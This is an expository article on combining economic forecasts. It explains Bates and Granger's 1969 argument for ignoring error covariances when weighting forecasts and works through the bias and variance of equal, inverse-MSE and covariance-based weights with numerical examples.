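# Bates and Granger's variance argument against covariance-based weights for combining forecasts

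## The decision to be made when several forecasts are combined

Forecast combination turns several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually with a weighted average. In the example that opens Fomby's lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts*, the head of a company's forecasting division has one sales forecast from the econometrics group and another from the regional sales managers, and needs a single figure. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, observed that most statisticians and businessmen in this position try to find out which forecast is better and discard the other. They thought this unwise when the aim is accuracy, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. That forecast may use variables that the other forecaster left out, or make a different assumption about how the variables are related.

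Anyone who combines forecasts must decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose there are m forecasts and a record of T past errors for each forecaster. The simple average gives every forecast the weight 1/m and does not use the record. Inverse-MSE weights are based on each forecaster's own mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared past errors, so a forecaster with half the MSE of another gets twice the weight. Covariance-based weights also account for how the forecasters' errors move together, so two forecasters who always make the same error do not count as two independent opinions.

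Covariance-based weights would be the best of the three if the true variances and covariances of the errors were known. In practice the combiner has to estimate them from T past periods, and a different stretch of history would have produced different weights. According to the variance argument, this variation can reduce accuracy by more than using the covariances improves it. The combiner then does better to ignore the covariances, or to estimate nothing and use the simple average. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the advice to ignore poorly estimated correlations to Bates and Granger. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, note that practitioners rarely favour estimated optimal weights over the simple average, and that Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, uses simple averages.

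### Measuring errors and how they move together

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. If inflation is 5% and the forecast was 2%, the error is 3 percentage points. The table shows made-up errors for two forecasters, A and B, over four periods.

| Period | A's error | B's error | A's error × B's error | Error of the simple average |
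|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean of the squares (MSE) | 5 | 5 | | 4 |

A's squared errors are 9, 1, 9 and 1, so A's MSE is 5, and B's is the same. The error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, so it can differ from the MSE. A forecaster who was exactly 2 too low every time would have an MSE of 4 and an error variance of zero. The two measures agree for A and B because each forecaster's errors average zero. A forecaster is unbiased if their errors have an expected value of zero, and most of the algebra for combining forecasts assumes that every forecaster is unbiased.

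The error covariance is the average product of the two forecasters' errors, each measured from its own mean. For A and B it is 3. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances, √5 each) gives the correlation ρ, which always lies between −1 and 1 and here is 3/5, or 0.6. A and B erred in the same direction in every period, though never by the same amount.

Real forecasters' errors are often far more correlated than this. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, studied predictions of US gross national product from four major econometric models and found error correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. Some of this correlation arises because forecasters share data and methods. Elliott and Liao's model includes a second cause, an unforeseeable shock to the outcome that enters every forecaster's error in full, alongside the forecaster's own noise.

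### Why averaging reduces squared error

In the table the simple average has an MSE of 4, against 5 for either forecaster alone. In period 1 the errors are 3 and 1, and their squares average 5. The averaged forecast has an error of 2, which squares to 4. Squaring penalises large errors more than proportionally, so replacing a large error and a small one with two middling ones lowers the average squared error. The reduction in any period is a quarter of the squared difference between the two errors, so it is zero only when the forecasters make the same error.

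None of this guarantees that the average will beat the better forecaster. For that the general formula is necessary. Put weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second. Because the weights sum to one, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two individual errors. Squaring it and taking expectations gives, for unbiased forecasts, a combined error variance of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

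where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two error variances. The last term contains the covariance, ρσ₁σ₂. A positive covariance makes the combination worse and a negative one makes it better, provided that both weights are positive.

When the two forecasters are equally accurate, with variance σ², setting w = 1/2 reduces the formula to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With σ² = 5 and ρ = 0.6, that is 4, as in the table. Uncorrelated errors would halve the variance. At the correlations Clemen and Winkler found, combining an equally accurate pair would reduce the variance by between 2% and 9%. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, points out that combining gives no gain at ρ = 1 and a perfect forecast at ρ = −1. Adding more forecasters does not help much if their errors are highly correlated. For m equally accurate forecasters with the same correlation between every pair, the variance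 of the simple average is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. With ρ = 0.9, ten forecasters bring it down to 0.91σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.9σ².

For two equally accurate forecasters, the best weight on each is 1/2 whatever the covariance, as Fomby's notes also state. The correlation affects only how much averaging helps. With three or more forecasters, equal accuracy is not enough to make equal weights optimal. Elliott and Liao explain that the simple average is optimal when every row of the covariance matrix (the table of all variances and covariances) has the same sum.

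Weights start to matter when accuracy differs. Suppose that A's true error variance is 4, B's is 9 and the correlation is 0.5, so that the covariance is 3. The formula then gives these results:

| Choice | Weight on A | Combined error variance |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | 9.00 |
| Simple average | 0.50 | 4.75 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.69 | 4.05 |
| Optimal weights | 0.86 | 3.86 |
| A alone | 1 | 4.00 |

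The simple average is worse here than A alone. The optimal weights reduce the simple average's error variance by about 19%, and inverse-MSE weights achieve roughly four-fifths of that reduction without using the covariance. These figures assume that the combiner knows the error variances, 4 and 9, and the covariance, 3, exactly.

### Two ways for weights to be wrong

In this example, the simple average puts a weight of 0.50 on A, while the best weight is 0.86. This gap of 0.36 is the weight bias, and a longer record would not change it. Estimates of the covariance-based weight on A centre roughly on 0.86, but any single estimate may be well above or below it. That scatter is the estimation variance, and it shrinks as T grows.

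Each fault can outweigh the other. Imagine an estimation method that lands 0.2 above the best weight half the time and 0.2 below it the other half. The combined error variance is then 4.14, clearly better than the simple average. If the method lands 0.4 above or below instead, the variance rises to 4.98 and the simple average wins, although the estimated weight is still right on average. The quantity to keep small is the average squared distance between the weight in use and the best weight, which equals the squared weight bias plus the estimation variance. (In the simplest case, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show, scatter raises the combined variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts.)

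Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, borrow this division of error from statistical learning theory. They say that equal weights minimise variance and ignore bias, while estimated optimal weights minimise bias and ignore variance. Inverse-MSE weights fall in between. In the example, they miss the best weight by 0.17 even when both variances are known exactly, but their estimates should vary less because the combiner doesn't have to estimate a covariance. Other restrictions, such as forbidding negative weights, have a similar effect. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), a tighter constraint typically lowers the upper bound on the variance but usually increases bias.

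If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight is 1/2. The simple average already uses that weight, so estimating it can only add noise. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, used this kind of estimation error to explain the puzzle, which is the repeated finding that the simple average does as well as or better than estimated optimal weights. Their result also applies when the forecasters are not exactly equal in accuracy. As Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) summarize it in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, the estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than the equal weight is.

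Weight bias is a property of the weights and is separate from any tendency of a forecaster to predict too high or too low. In the example, A and B are both unbiased, but the simple average of their forecasts has a weight bias of 0.36. In the literature, "bias" can also describe the combined forecast. Claeskens and colleagues show that estimated weights can make the combined forecast biased even when every individual forecast is unbiased, because the weights may be correlated with the forecasts they multiply.

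### How many numbers the record has to supply

With m forecasters, inverse-MSE weights require one number per forecaster, while covariance-based weights require m variances and a covariance for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

| Forecasters | Simple average | Inverse-MSE weights | Covariance-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 55 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 210 |

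Ten forecasters making quarterly forecasts for five years produce 200 errors, from which the combiner must estimate 55 variances and covariances. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the 55 numbers are used only to calculate ten weights, and since the weights sum to one, nine of them determine the tenth. Elliott and Liao stress that combining m forecasts amounts to an ordinary regression with m − 1 coefficients. Such regressions generally work well, so they find the method's poor record in this field surprising. But when there are fewer past periods than forecasters, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse and the usual formula gives no weights.

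High correlation makes matters worse well before that limit. With the variances still at 4 and 9, the best weight on A is 1.24 at ρ = 0.8, 1.64 at 0.9 and 2.06 at 0.95. The weight on B is negative in each case, because B's errors are mostly an enlarged copy of A's, and subtracting some of B cancels part of A's error. This would be a gain if the combiner knew ρ, but a combiner who has to guess from a few years of data whether ρ is 0.8 or 0.95 can get the weights badly wrong. A longer record takes time to collect, and Clemen and Winkler warn that older errors may come from a process that has since changed.

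They printed some extreme cases from their own data. They had estimated the ten variances and covariances of the four econometric models from only five past periods. In one case, the four forecasts of growth were 8.456, 7.395, 3.258 and 7.564. The covariance-based weights ranged from −2.364 on the first to 3.355 on the third, and the combined forecast was −9.012. Actual growth was 6.804, and the simple average of the four forecasts was 6.668.

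## What Bates and Granger did in 1969

### Barnard's airline forecasts

Bates and Granger started from a result about the simple average of two forecasts, which needs no estimated weights. In 1963 Barnard compared exponential smoothing, which adjusts each new forecast by a fraction of the latest error, with the new Box–Jenkins method, which fits a statistical model of how a series depends on its own past. Both were used to forecast the world's airline passenger miles one month ahead. In *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* (1989), Granger recalled that Box–Jenkins had won the comparison, but that a simple average of the two forecasts outperformed both. The obvious next step was to ask whether a weighted combination would do better.

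John Bates and Granger published their paper in *Operational Research Quarterly* in 1969. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts – forty years later*, calls it the first general analysis of how to combine point forecasts. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits both Bates and Granger and Reid, who published on the problem in 1968 and 1969. He also notes that Crane and Crotty had suggested combining forecasts by regression in 1967.

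Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the 1969 paper's table of monthly errors for 1953.

| Month (1953) | Exponential smoothing | Box–Jenkins | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
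| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
| MSE | 196 | 188 | 150 |

The average's MSE is 20% lower than that of Box–Jenkins, the better of the two forecasts. Most of the improvement comes from months when the two forecasts had errors of opposite sign, especially July. In November, when both errors were −12, averaging did not reduce the error.

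### The weight that minimises squared error

Barnard's average fixes both weights at 1/2. To find the best weight, take the formula for the combined error variance, w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂, differentiate it with respect to w and set the result to zero. The solution is

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

for the first forecast, and 1 − w* for the second. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' errors. Call it D. It is positive unless the two errors always differ by the same amount, so the solution is a minimum. Putting w* back into the formula gives the error variance under optimal weights:

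V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / D

Any other weight w gives a variance of V* + (w − w*)²D. The variance is therefore V* + (1 − w*)²D for the first forecast alone (w = 1) and V* + w*²D for the second alone (w = 0). Neither can be lower than V*, so the optimal combination never has a higher variance than the better forecast. In the earlier example, forecasters A and B have variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, so D is 7, w* is 6/7 and V* is 27/7, or about 3.86, compared with 4 for A alone.

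Wallis remarks that the idea of an inferior forecast improving a better one might have seemed counterintuitive. It usually can, because the inferior forecaster's errors partly differ from the better one's. It cannot when w* is exactly 0 or 1. If A is the better forecaster, this happens when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂, which is 2/3 for A and B. B gets a positive weight below that correlation and a negative weight above it. A forecast that cannot be improved by combining it with another is "conditionally efficient" with respect to the other, a term that Clements traces to work by Nelson in 1972 and by Granger and Newbold in 1973.

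Bates and Granger made the weights sum to one so that combining unbiased forecasts would give an unbiased result. When the forecasts are biased, the formula still finds the weights with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) among those that sum to one, if the combiner replaces the variances with MSEs and the covariance with the mean product of the errors. The formula cannot remove a bias that both forecasts share. The usual remedy, described by Clements, is to add a constant to the combination.

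### Five ways to compute weights from past errors

In practice the combiner has to put estimates into the formula. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the sums of the two forecasters' squared errors over some stretch of the past, and P the sum of the products of their errors. The covariance-based weight on the first forecast is then

(Q₂ − P) / (Q₁ + Q₂ − 2P)

Clements points out that regressing one forecaster's error on the difference between the two errors, without an intercept, gives the same answer.

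Leaving out P gives the inverse-MSE weight, Q₂/(Q₁ + Q₂). With m forecasters, each one's weight is 1/MSE divided by the sum of 1/MSE over all m. These weights always lie between 0 and 1, while covariance-based weights can fall outside that range.

For two forecasters, the optimal weight on the first forecast differs from 1/2 by (σ₂² − σ₁²)/2D. The inverse-MSE weight differs from 1/2 by the same numerator over 2(σ₁² + σ₂²). When the covariance is positive, D is smaller than σ₁² + σ₂², so inverse-MSE weights favour the better forecaster by less than the optimal weights do, and lie between the optimal weights and the simple average. When the covariance is negative, they favour the better forecaster by more than the optimal weights do, though negative covariances are rare among real forecasters.

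Bates and Granger considered several ways to estimate the weights without settling on one. Their paper dealt only with pairs of forecasts, but Wang and colleagues extend five of the paper's procedures to any number. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

| Procedure | How it sets the weights | Uses the covariance? |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed inverse-MSE | Inverse-MSE weights from the last ν periods | No |
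| Windowed covariance | The optimal-weight formula, with estimates from the last ν periods | Yes |
| Smoothed inverse-MSE | α times the previous weight, plus 1 − α times the windowed inverse-MSE weight | No |
| Discounted inverse-MSE | Inverse-MSE weights from the whole record, with recent errors counting for more | No |
| Discounted covariance | The optimal-weight formula from the whole record, with recent errors counting for more | Yes |

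The discounted procedures multiply the squared errors, and any products of errors they use, from period t by γᵗ, where γ is at least 1. If γ is 1, every period counts equally. If it is 1.25, each period counts for four-fifths as much as the one after it.

Bates and Granger knew, according to Clements, that the forecasters' relative accuracy might change, so all five procedures can adapt to it. But a short window or heavy discounting leaves fewer effective observations, and Wang and colleagues cite Timmermann's warning that such schemes work quite poorly when the relationship between the errors is stable. Two of the procedures therefore have noise from both the short memory and the estimated covariance.

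### The procedures on the airline errors

In the summary of *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger concluded that the combined airline forecasts could have a lower MSE than either original set. The 1953 errors help show how the choice of combining procedure affects the MSE.

Over the whole year, Q₁ is 2,353 for exponential smoothing, Q₂ is 2,252 for Box–Jenkins and P is 1,297. The covariance-based weight on exponential smoothing is 0.47 and the inverse-MSE weight is 0.49. Both combinations have an MSE of 149.9, against 150.0 for the simple average. The two forecasts were so close in accuracy that no weighting could have improved much on the simple average.

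Someone combining the forecasts during 1953 would not have had the whole year's errors. Suppose they waited for six months of errors, then set new weights each month from July to December using only earlier months. The table shows the results for a six-month window, an α of 0.5 (starting from equal weights) and a γ of 1.25. These settings are arbitrary, so the results only illustrate how the procedures behave and are not the ones Bates and Granger published.

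| Procedure | July weight on exponential smoothing | July error | MSE, July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.50 | −7.0 | 94 |
| Smoothed inverse-MSE | 0.57 | −9.3 | 101 |
| Discounted inverse-MSE | 0.64 | −11.6 | 107 |
| Windowed inverse-MSE | 0.64 | −11.7 | 108 |
| Windowed covariance | 1.26 | −32.9 | 267 |
| Discounted covariance | 1.42 | −38.3 | 327 |

Both covariance procedures do worse than exponential smoothing alone, which has an MSE of 228 over these months. Box–Jenkins alone has an MSE of 86 and beats every combination.

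From January to June, Box–Jenkins had the larger error every month. In March, April and June, when both methods made their biggest errors, they erred in the same direction. The formula therefore gave Box–Jenkins a negative weight. The trouble came in July, when exponential smoothing was 24 too high and Box–Jenkins was 10 too low. A positive weight on Box–Jenkins would have offset some of the error, but the negative weight made it larger.

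The weight moved so far because its denominator is small. For January to June, Q₁ + Q₂ is 2,717, but subtracting 2P leaves only 493, so a few products of errors can change the ratio a lot. When July's errors replace January's in the window, the windowed covariance weight falls from 1.26 to 0.58, while the windowed inverse-MSE weight falls only from 0.64 to 0.54.

The bad result comes from one month, July, in a test of only six. From August to December, the MSEs of all six methods lie between 99 and 104, and discounted covariance has the lowest. Capping weights at 1 would also have limited the damage, although the windowed covariance procedure would still have had a July error of −24 and an MSE of 183. The example shows how estimated covariances can do harm, but the test is too short to establish how often they do.

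Liu and Vasnev found a larger gain in the same table without changing the weights. The simple average's errors tend to persist from month to month, with a correlation of about 0.54 between successive errors. Adding half of the last error to the next forecast reduces the year's MSE from 150 to 103. Some of this gain comes from hindsight, because the factor of one half is close to the correlation in those same errors. Even so, better weights could not have reduced the MSE for 1953 by nearly as much.

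### The output index for gas, electricity and water

The airline forecasters were about equally accurate. The paper's second example, in its appendix, is more useful for telling the methods apart because one forecast is much better than the other. It uses an annual index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector, which rose from 58 in 1948 to 145 in 1965. One forecast extends a straight line fitted to the index up to the previous year, and the other extends an exponential curve, which has a constant growth rate. For 1950, the only past values were 58 and 62. The straight line predicted 66 and the exponential curve 66.3. The index was actually 67, so the errors were 1.0 and 0.7.

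Both forecasts use the same data and differ only in the assumed shape of the trend. Bates and Granger warned that this kind of difference does not necessarily make a combination more accurate than the better forecast, though they said it sometimes can.

Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, returned to this data set, and Clements later printed recalculated errors for 1950 to 1965:

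| Year | Linear | Exponential | Year | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1958 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| 1951 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1959 | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| 1952 | −2.5 | −3.4 | 1960 | 1.9 | −2.1 |
| 1953 | −2.2 | −3.3 | 1961 | 3.2 | −1.4 |
| 1954 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1962 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 1955 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1963 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| 1956 | 0.4 | −1.7 | 1964 | 6.1 | −0.9 |
| 1957 | 0.0 | −2.5 | 1965 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

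From these rounded figures, the sum of squared errors is 261.4 for the linear trend and 84.6 for the exponential trend. The sum of the products is 47.1. The covariance-based weight on the linear forecast is therefore

(84.6 − 47.1) / (261.4 + 84.6 − 94.2) = 0.15

and the inverse-MSE weight is 84.6/346.0, or 0.24.

| Choice | Weight on the linear forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend alone | 1 | 261 |
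| Simple average | 0.50 | 110 |
| Exponential trend alone | 0 | 85 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.24 | 81 |
| Covariance-based weights | 0.15 | 79 |

Clements reports a weight of 0.16 and a sum of 78.8; the small differences come from rounding.

Dropping the covariance raises the sum of squares here by only about 3%, and the combination still beats the exponential trend. Equal weights raise it by 39% and do worse than the exponential trend alone. The linear forecast's MSE is about three times that of the exponential forecast, so giving the linear forecast half the weight adds a lot of error. Equal weights did no harm in the airline data because the two MSEs there differed by only 4%.

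The comparison favours the covariance-based weights because they were fitted to the same 16 errors used to evaluate them in the table. No other fixed weight could have produced a lower sum. Clements points out that nobody could have used the fixed weight of 0.16 at the time, since calculating it requires the errors up to 1965. Someone combining the forecasts in 1957 had seen the linear trend do better than the exponential one, and had no reason to give the linear trend so little weight. Its large errors, all underpredictions, came in the 1960s.

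Clements attributes the gain from combining to opposite biases. From 1955 to 1961, the exponential trend tended to predict too much and the linear trend too little, so averaging cancelled some of each one's bias. Correcting the biases directly changes the comparison considerably.

### Who argued for ignoring the covariances

Writers cite the 1969 paper for two recommendations that are easy to confuse. The first is to ignore the covariances and weight each forecaster by past accuracy. The second is to ignore the past record and use equal weights. As the output index shows, the first can do well where the second does badly. Evidence that inverse-MSE weights beat covariance-based weights supports the first recommendation, but it doesn't show that forecasters of unequal accuracy should get equal weights.

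The first recommendation has the stronger connection to the paper. Three of the five procedures leave out the covariance, and Wang and colleagues attribute to Bates and Granger the argument that correlations can be poorly estimated in practice and should be ignored. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, also credits them with the suggestion to ignore covariances, and treats it separately from simple averaging. (He describes each weight as the forecaster's share of the total error variance. Taken literally, that would give the worst forecaster the most weight. The formulas in Wang and colleagues use the reciprocals.)

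According to Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Bates and Granger had already noted that simple averaging performed well against combinations that used the correlations, and this led them to consider methods that were less than optimal in theory. On this account, they observed the forecast combination puzzle early and responded by simplifying how they estimated the weights.

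Granger described the paper more neutrally in 1989. He wrote that it set out the theory of optimal weights and then tested estimates of them, along with "some suboptimal weights", on real forecasts. "Suboptimal" describes how the weights would perform if the variances and covariances were known, so they could still have done better than the estimated optimal weights in practice. In their summary of the paper, Bates and Granger mention different methods of deriving the weights but do not recommend ignoring covariances.

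Clemen, reviewing the first twenty years of the literature, credits that recommendation to Newbold and Granger's 1974 paper. He says Bates and Granger developed and tested a number of techniques, while Newbold and Granger demonstrated that one should ignore correlations when estimating weights, because weighted averages that relied on estimated correlations performed poorly. He adds that Winkler and Makridakis reconfirmed this in 1983. Wang and colleagues describe the same two studies as confirming an argument that Bates and Granger had already made. The wider evidence comes from the later studies. The two accounts are compatible if the 1969 paper proposed the idea from a small example and the later studies tested it on many more series.

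The reason for distrusting the weights is also less settled than the usual citation implies. Besides estimation variance, a weight can be wrong because the best weight has changed since the record began. Elliott names Bates and Granger among those who suggested that unstable weights might cause difficulty. Procedures with short windows or discounting address that instability but increase estimation variance. A combiner who believes that the best weights are stable should use a long record, which leaves less reason to ignore the covariances.

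None of these accounts credits the 1969 paper with a formula for the accuracy lost by estimating weights. Concern about whether weights can be estimated is much older. Clemen notes that Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818, then concluded that it could not be used without knowing the distribution of the errors. In 2002, Hendry and Clements described in words the trade-off between the uncertainty added by estimating the weights and the benefit of choosing the best ones. Smith and Wallis formalized it in 2009.

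## Calculating what it costs to estimate the weights

For two forecasters, we can calculate in a few lines of algebra how much accuracy the simple average loses through bias in its weights and how much covariance-based weights lose through estimation variance. Comparing the two losses shows how long the record of past forecasts must be before estimated weights become more accurate than the simple average.

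The algebra assumes that both forecasters are unbiased, that their error variances and correlation never change, and that errors are independent from one period to the next. In the example used throughout, forecaster 1's errors have a standard deviation of 1, forecaster 2's have a standard deviation of 1.1, and the correlation is 0.8. The covariance is then 0.88, and D, the variance of the difference between the two errors, is 1 + 1.21 − 1.76 = 0.45. The best weight on forecaster 1 is w* = 0.33/0.45 = 0.733, which gives the combined forecast an MSE of V* = 0.968, compared with 1 for forecaster 1 alone and 1.21 for forecaster 2 alone.

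### What a wrong weight costs

Call the two errors e₁ and e₂, and their difference d = e₂ − e₁. With a weight of w on forecaster 1, the combined error is e₂ − wd. With the best weight it is u = e₂ − w*d. Subtracting one from the other shows that any other weight gives a combined error of

u − (w − w*)d

The optimal error u and the difference d are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, moving the weight slightly in one direction would reduce the variance, and w* would not be the best weight. The variances of the two parts therefore add up, which explains the formula given earlier:

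MSE = V* + D(w − w*)²

The MSE of the simple average exceeds the minimum by D(1/2 − w*)². In the example, this excess is 0.45 × 0.233² = 0.0245, which gives an MSE of 0.9925.

The outcome cancels out of d, leaving forecast 1 minus forecast 2. A wrong weight therefore does more harm the further apart the forecasts are, and none when they agree. Whoever combines the forecasts can see this gap before the outcome is known.

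### How far an estimated weight strays

The covariance-based weight is the slope from a regression of e₂ on d without an intercept. Since e₂ = w*d + u, the estimate misses the best weight by

ŵ − w* = Σud / Σd²

where the sums run over the T past periods. In a long record the denominator is close to TD. The numerator adds up T independent products, each with a mean of zero and, if the errors are normal, a variance of V*D. The variance of the estimated weight is therefore about TV*D/(TD)², which simplifies to V*/(TD).

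Multiplying this by D, as in the MSE formula above, gives the loss of accuracy. D cancels, so estimating the weight raises the expected MSE by about V*/T. Whatever the variances and the correlation, this increase is about 1/T of the minimum MSE, or 5% with 20 past periods and 1% with 100.

In the example, the estimated weight on forecaster 1 has a standard deviation of 0.33 when T is 20. With five years of quarterly errors, the estimate would fall between about 0.41 and 1.06 two-thirds of the time. It would exceed 1 about one-fifth of the time, giving forecaster 2 a negative weight. With 100 periods, the standard deviation falls to 0.15.

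The simple average has the lower expected MSE when its own cost is below V*/T, that is, when

T < V* / [D(1/2 − w*)²]

For these two forecasters, the right-hand side is 0.968/0.0245, or about 40 periods. As Wallis states the condition, equal weights can be more efficient when the squared bias is less than the estimation variance.

At the break-even length, the estimated weight is closer than 1/2 to the best weight about two-thirds of the time. The two methods still tie in expected MSE because the remaining estimates miss by more, and squaring amplifies large misses.

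Estimating the weights can also cancel the usual advantage of combining forecasts. Forecaster 1's error variance is only 0.032 higher than that of the optimal combination. With fewer than about 30 periods of data, estimation error adds more than this to the variance of the combined forecast, so forecaster 1 alone is more accurate than a combination with covariance-based weights. The simple average is more accurate than forecaster 1 at any record length.

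A combiner who uses the same record to choose the weight and to judge it will not see the problem. With 20 periods, the fitted weight's expected MSE on those periods is V*(1 − 1/T), or 0.92, which appears to improve on the simple average by 0.073. On the next outcome, its expected MSE is 0.024 higher than the simple average's.

Fat-tailed errors make the estimated weight more variable if large values of u and d tend to occur in the same periods, because those few periods then dominate the regression. For errors that follow a bivariate t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, the large-sample variance of the weight doubles. This moves the break-even point in the example from about 40 periods to about 80.

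### What moves the break-even point

Substituting the formulas for V*, D and w* into the break-even condition gives a simpler expression. If r is the ratio of the two standard deviations, σ₂/σ₁, the break-even length is

T = 4(1 − ρ²) / (r − 1/r)²

The combiner needs only the forecasters' relative accuracy and the correlation of their errors. The table shows the break-even length in periods.

| Ratio of standard deviations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
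|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 420 | 315 | 151 | 41 |
| 1.10 | 110 | 82 | 40 | 11 |
| 1.20 | 30 | 22 | 11 | 3 |

The length of the record required depends most on the forecasters' relative accuracy. Halving the gap between their standard deviations, from 10% to 5%, makes the required record almost four times as long. If the forecasters are equally accurate, no record is long enough for estimated weights to beat the simple average, because it is already optimal.

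High correlation makes the estimated weight erratic, yet the break-even length falls across each row. For a given ratio of standard deviations, a higher correlation makes D smaller and moves the best weight further from 1/2, so the simple average loses more. The loss from estimation is still V*/T.

The rows hold the accuracy ratio fixed, but it may vary among real forecasters. Suppose that the unforeseeable shock in Elliott and Liao's model, which enters every forecaster's error, becomes more volatile and adds 1 to both variances and to the covariance in the example. D and w* don't change, so the simple average's error variance still exceeds the minimum by 0.0245. But V* rises to 1.968, and the break-even length doubles to about 80 periods even though the correlation has risen from 0.80 to 0.89. The shared shock makes the estimated weight noisier without increasing the gain from a better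 weight. High correlation therefore favours covariance-based weights only if one forecaster remains clearly more accurate than the other.

For normal errors, an exact result can replace the approximation. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, derives the variance of the estimated weight for two forecasts as V*/[D(T − 3)]. The 3 applies when the combiner also estimates each forecaster's mean error, and becomes 2 if the combiner assumes the means are zero. The break-even in the example rises to 42 or 43 periods. One sign in the thesis is worth checking, because its expression for two forecasts has a plus before the correlation term where the general theorem implies a minus. The plus would make the calculated loss from estimating the weights nearly nine times too large here. Blanc and Setzer (2016) used a model of this kind to derive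 boundaries for managers choosing between the simple average and optimal weights.

The 1990 guidelines of Schmittlein and colleagues, as summarised by Blanc, recommend the simple average for records of ten periods or fewer if the standard deviations differ by at most 20% and the correlation is between −0.6 and 0.6. At the edge of that region the formula puts the break-even at 19 periods, so the rule is cautious about recommending the simple average. For 25 periods or more, the guidelines recommend it only if the standard deviations differ by at most 10% and the correlation is between −0.4 and 0.4. The break-even at that edge is about 92 periods. Neither rule covers the correlations above 0.8 that Clemen and Winkler found among econometric models.

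These calculations use the true standard deviations and correlation. A combiner who inserts estimates from the same short record gets an unreliable answer. In the example, the true ratio of standard deviations is 1.1, but an estimate from 20 periods would typically fall between 0.96 and 1.26. At 1.26 the formula gives a break-even of seven periods, and the combiner would wrongly conclude that the record was long enough. Evidence from outside the record, such as the same forecasters' accuracy on related series, is more useful.

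### Why ignoring the covariance steadies the weight

In the example, the inverse-MSE weight w converges to 1.21/2.21 = 0.548 rather than the optimal 0.733. This bias adds 0.45 × 0.186² = 0.0155 to the combined forecast's error variance, however long the record is. For normal errors, the variance of w is about 4w²(1 − w)²(1 − ρ²)/T, or 0.088/T, compared with 2.15/T for the covariance-based weight. Multiplying 0.088/T by D = 0.45 shows that estimating w adds only 0.04/T to the error variance.

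| Method | Weight it aims at | Extra MSE, T = 20 | Extra MSE, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.50 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.55 | 0.0175 | 0.0159 |
| Covariance-based weights | 0.73 | 0.0484 | 0.0097 |

Of the three methods, inverse-MSE weights are best with 20 periods and covariance-based weights are best with 100. Covariance-based weights overtake the simple average at about 40 periods and inverse-MSE weights at about 60. Inverse-MSE weights overtake the simple average after only about five periods, though a large-sample approximation is rough with so few. The choice of method makes only a modest difference throughout, since the largest figure in the table is 5% of the minimum MSE, and at 40 periods the three methods are within 1% of each other.

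The two weights differ in variance because they have different denominators. The covariance-based weight differs from 1/2 by (Q₂ − Q₁) / [2(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2P)], where Q₁ and Q₂ are the sums of squared errors and P is the sum of the products of the errors. The inverse-MSE weight differs from 1/2 by (Q₂ − Q₁) / [2(Q₁ + Q₂)]. If the forecasters are equally accurate, the numerator differs from zero only by chance, and the covariance-based denominator is about 1 − ρ times the inverse-MSE denominator. The covariance-based weight therefore moves about 1/(1 − ρ) times as far from 1/2, and its variance is about 1/(1 − ρ)² times as large. At ρ = 0.8, it moves five times as far and has 25 times the variance. When the correlation is negative, the covariance-based weight has the smaller variance.

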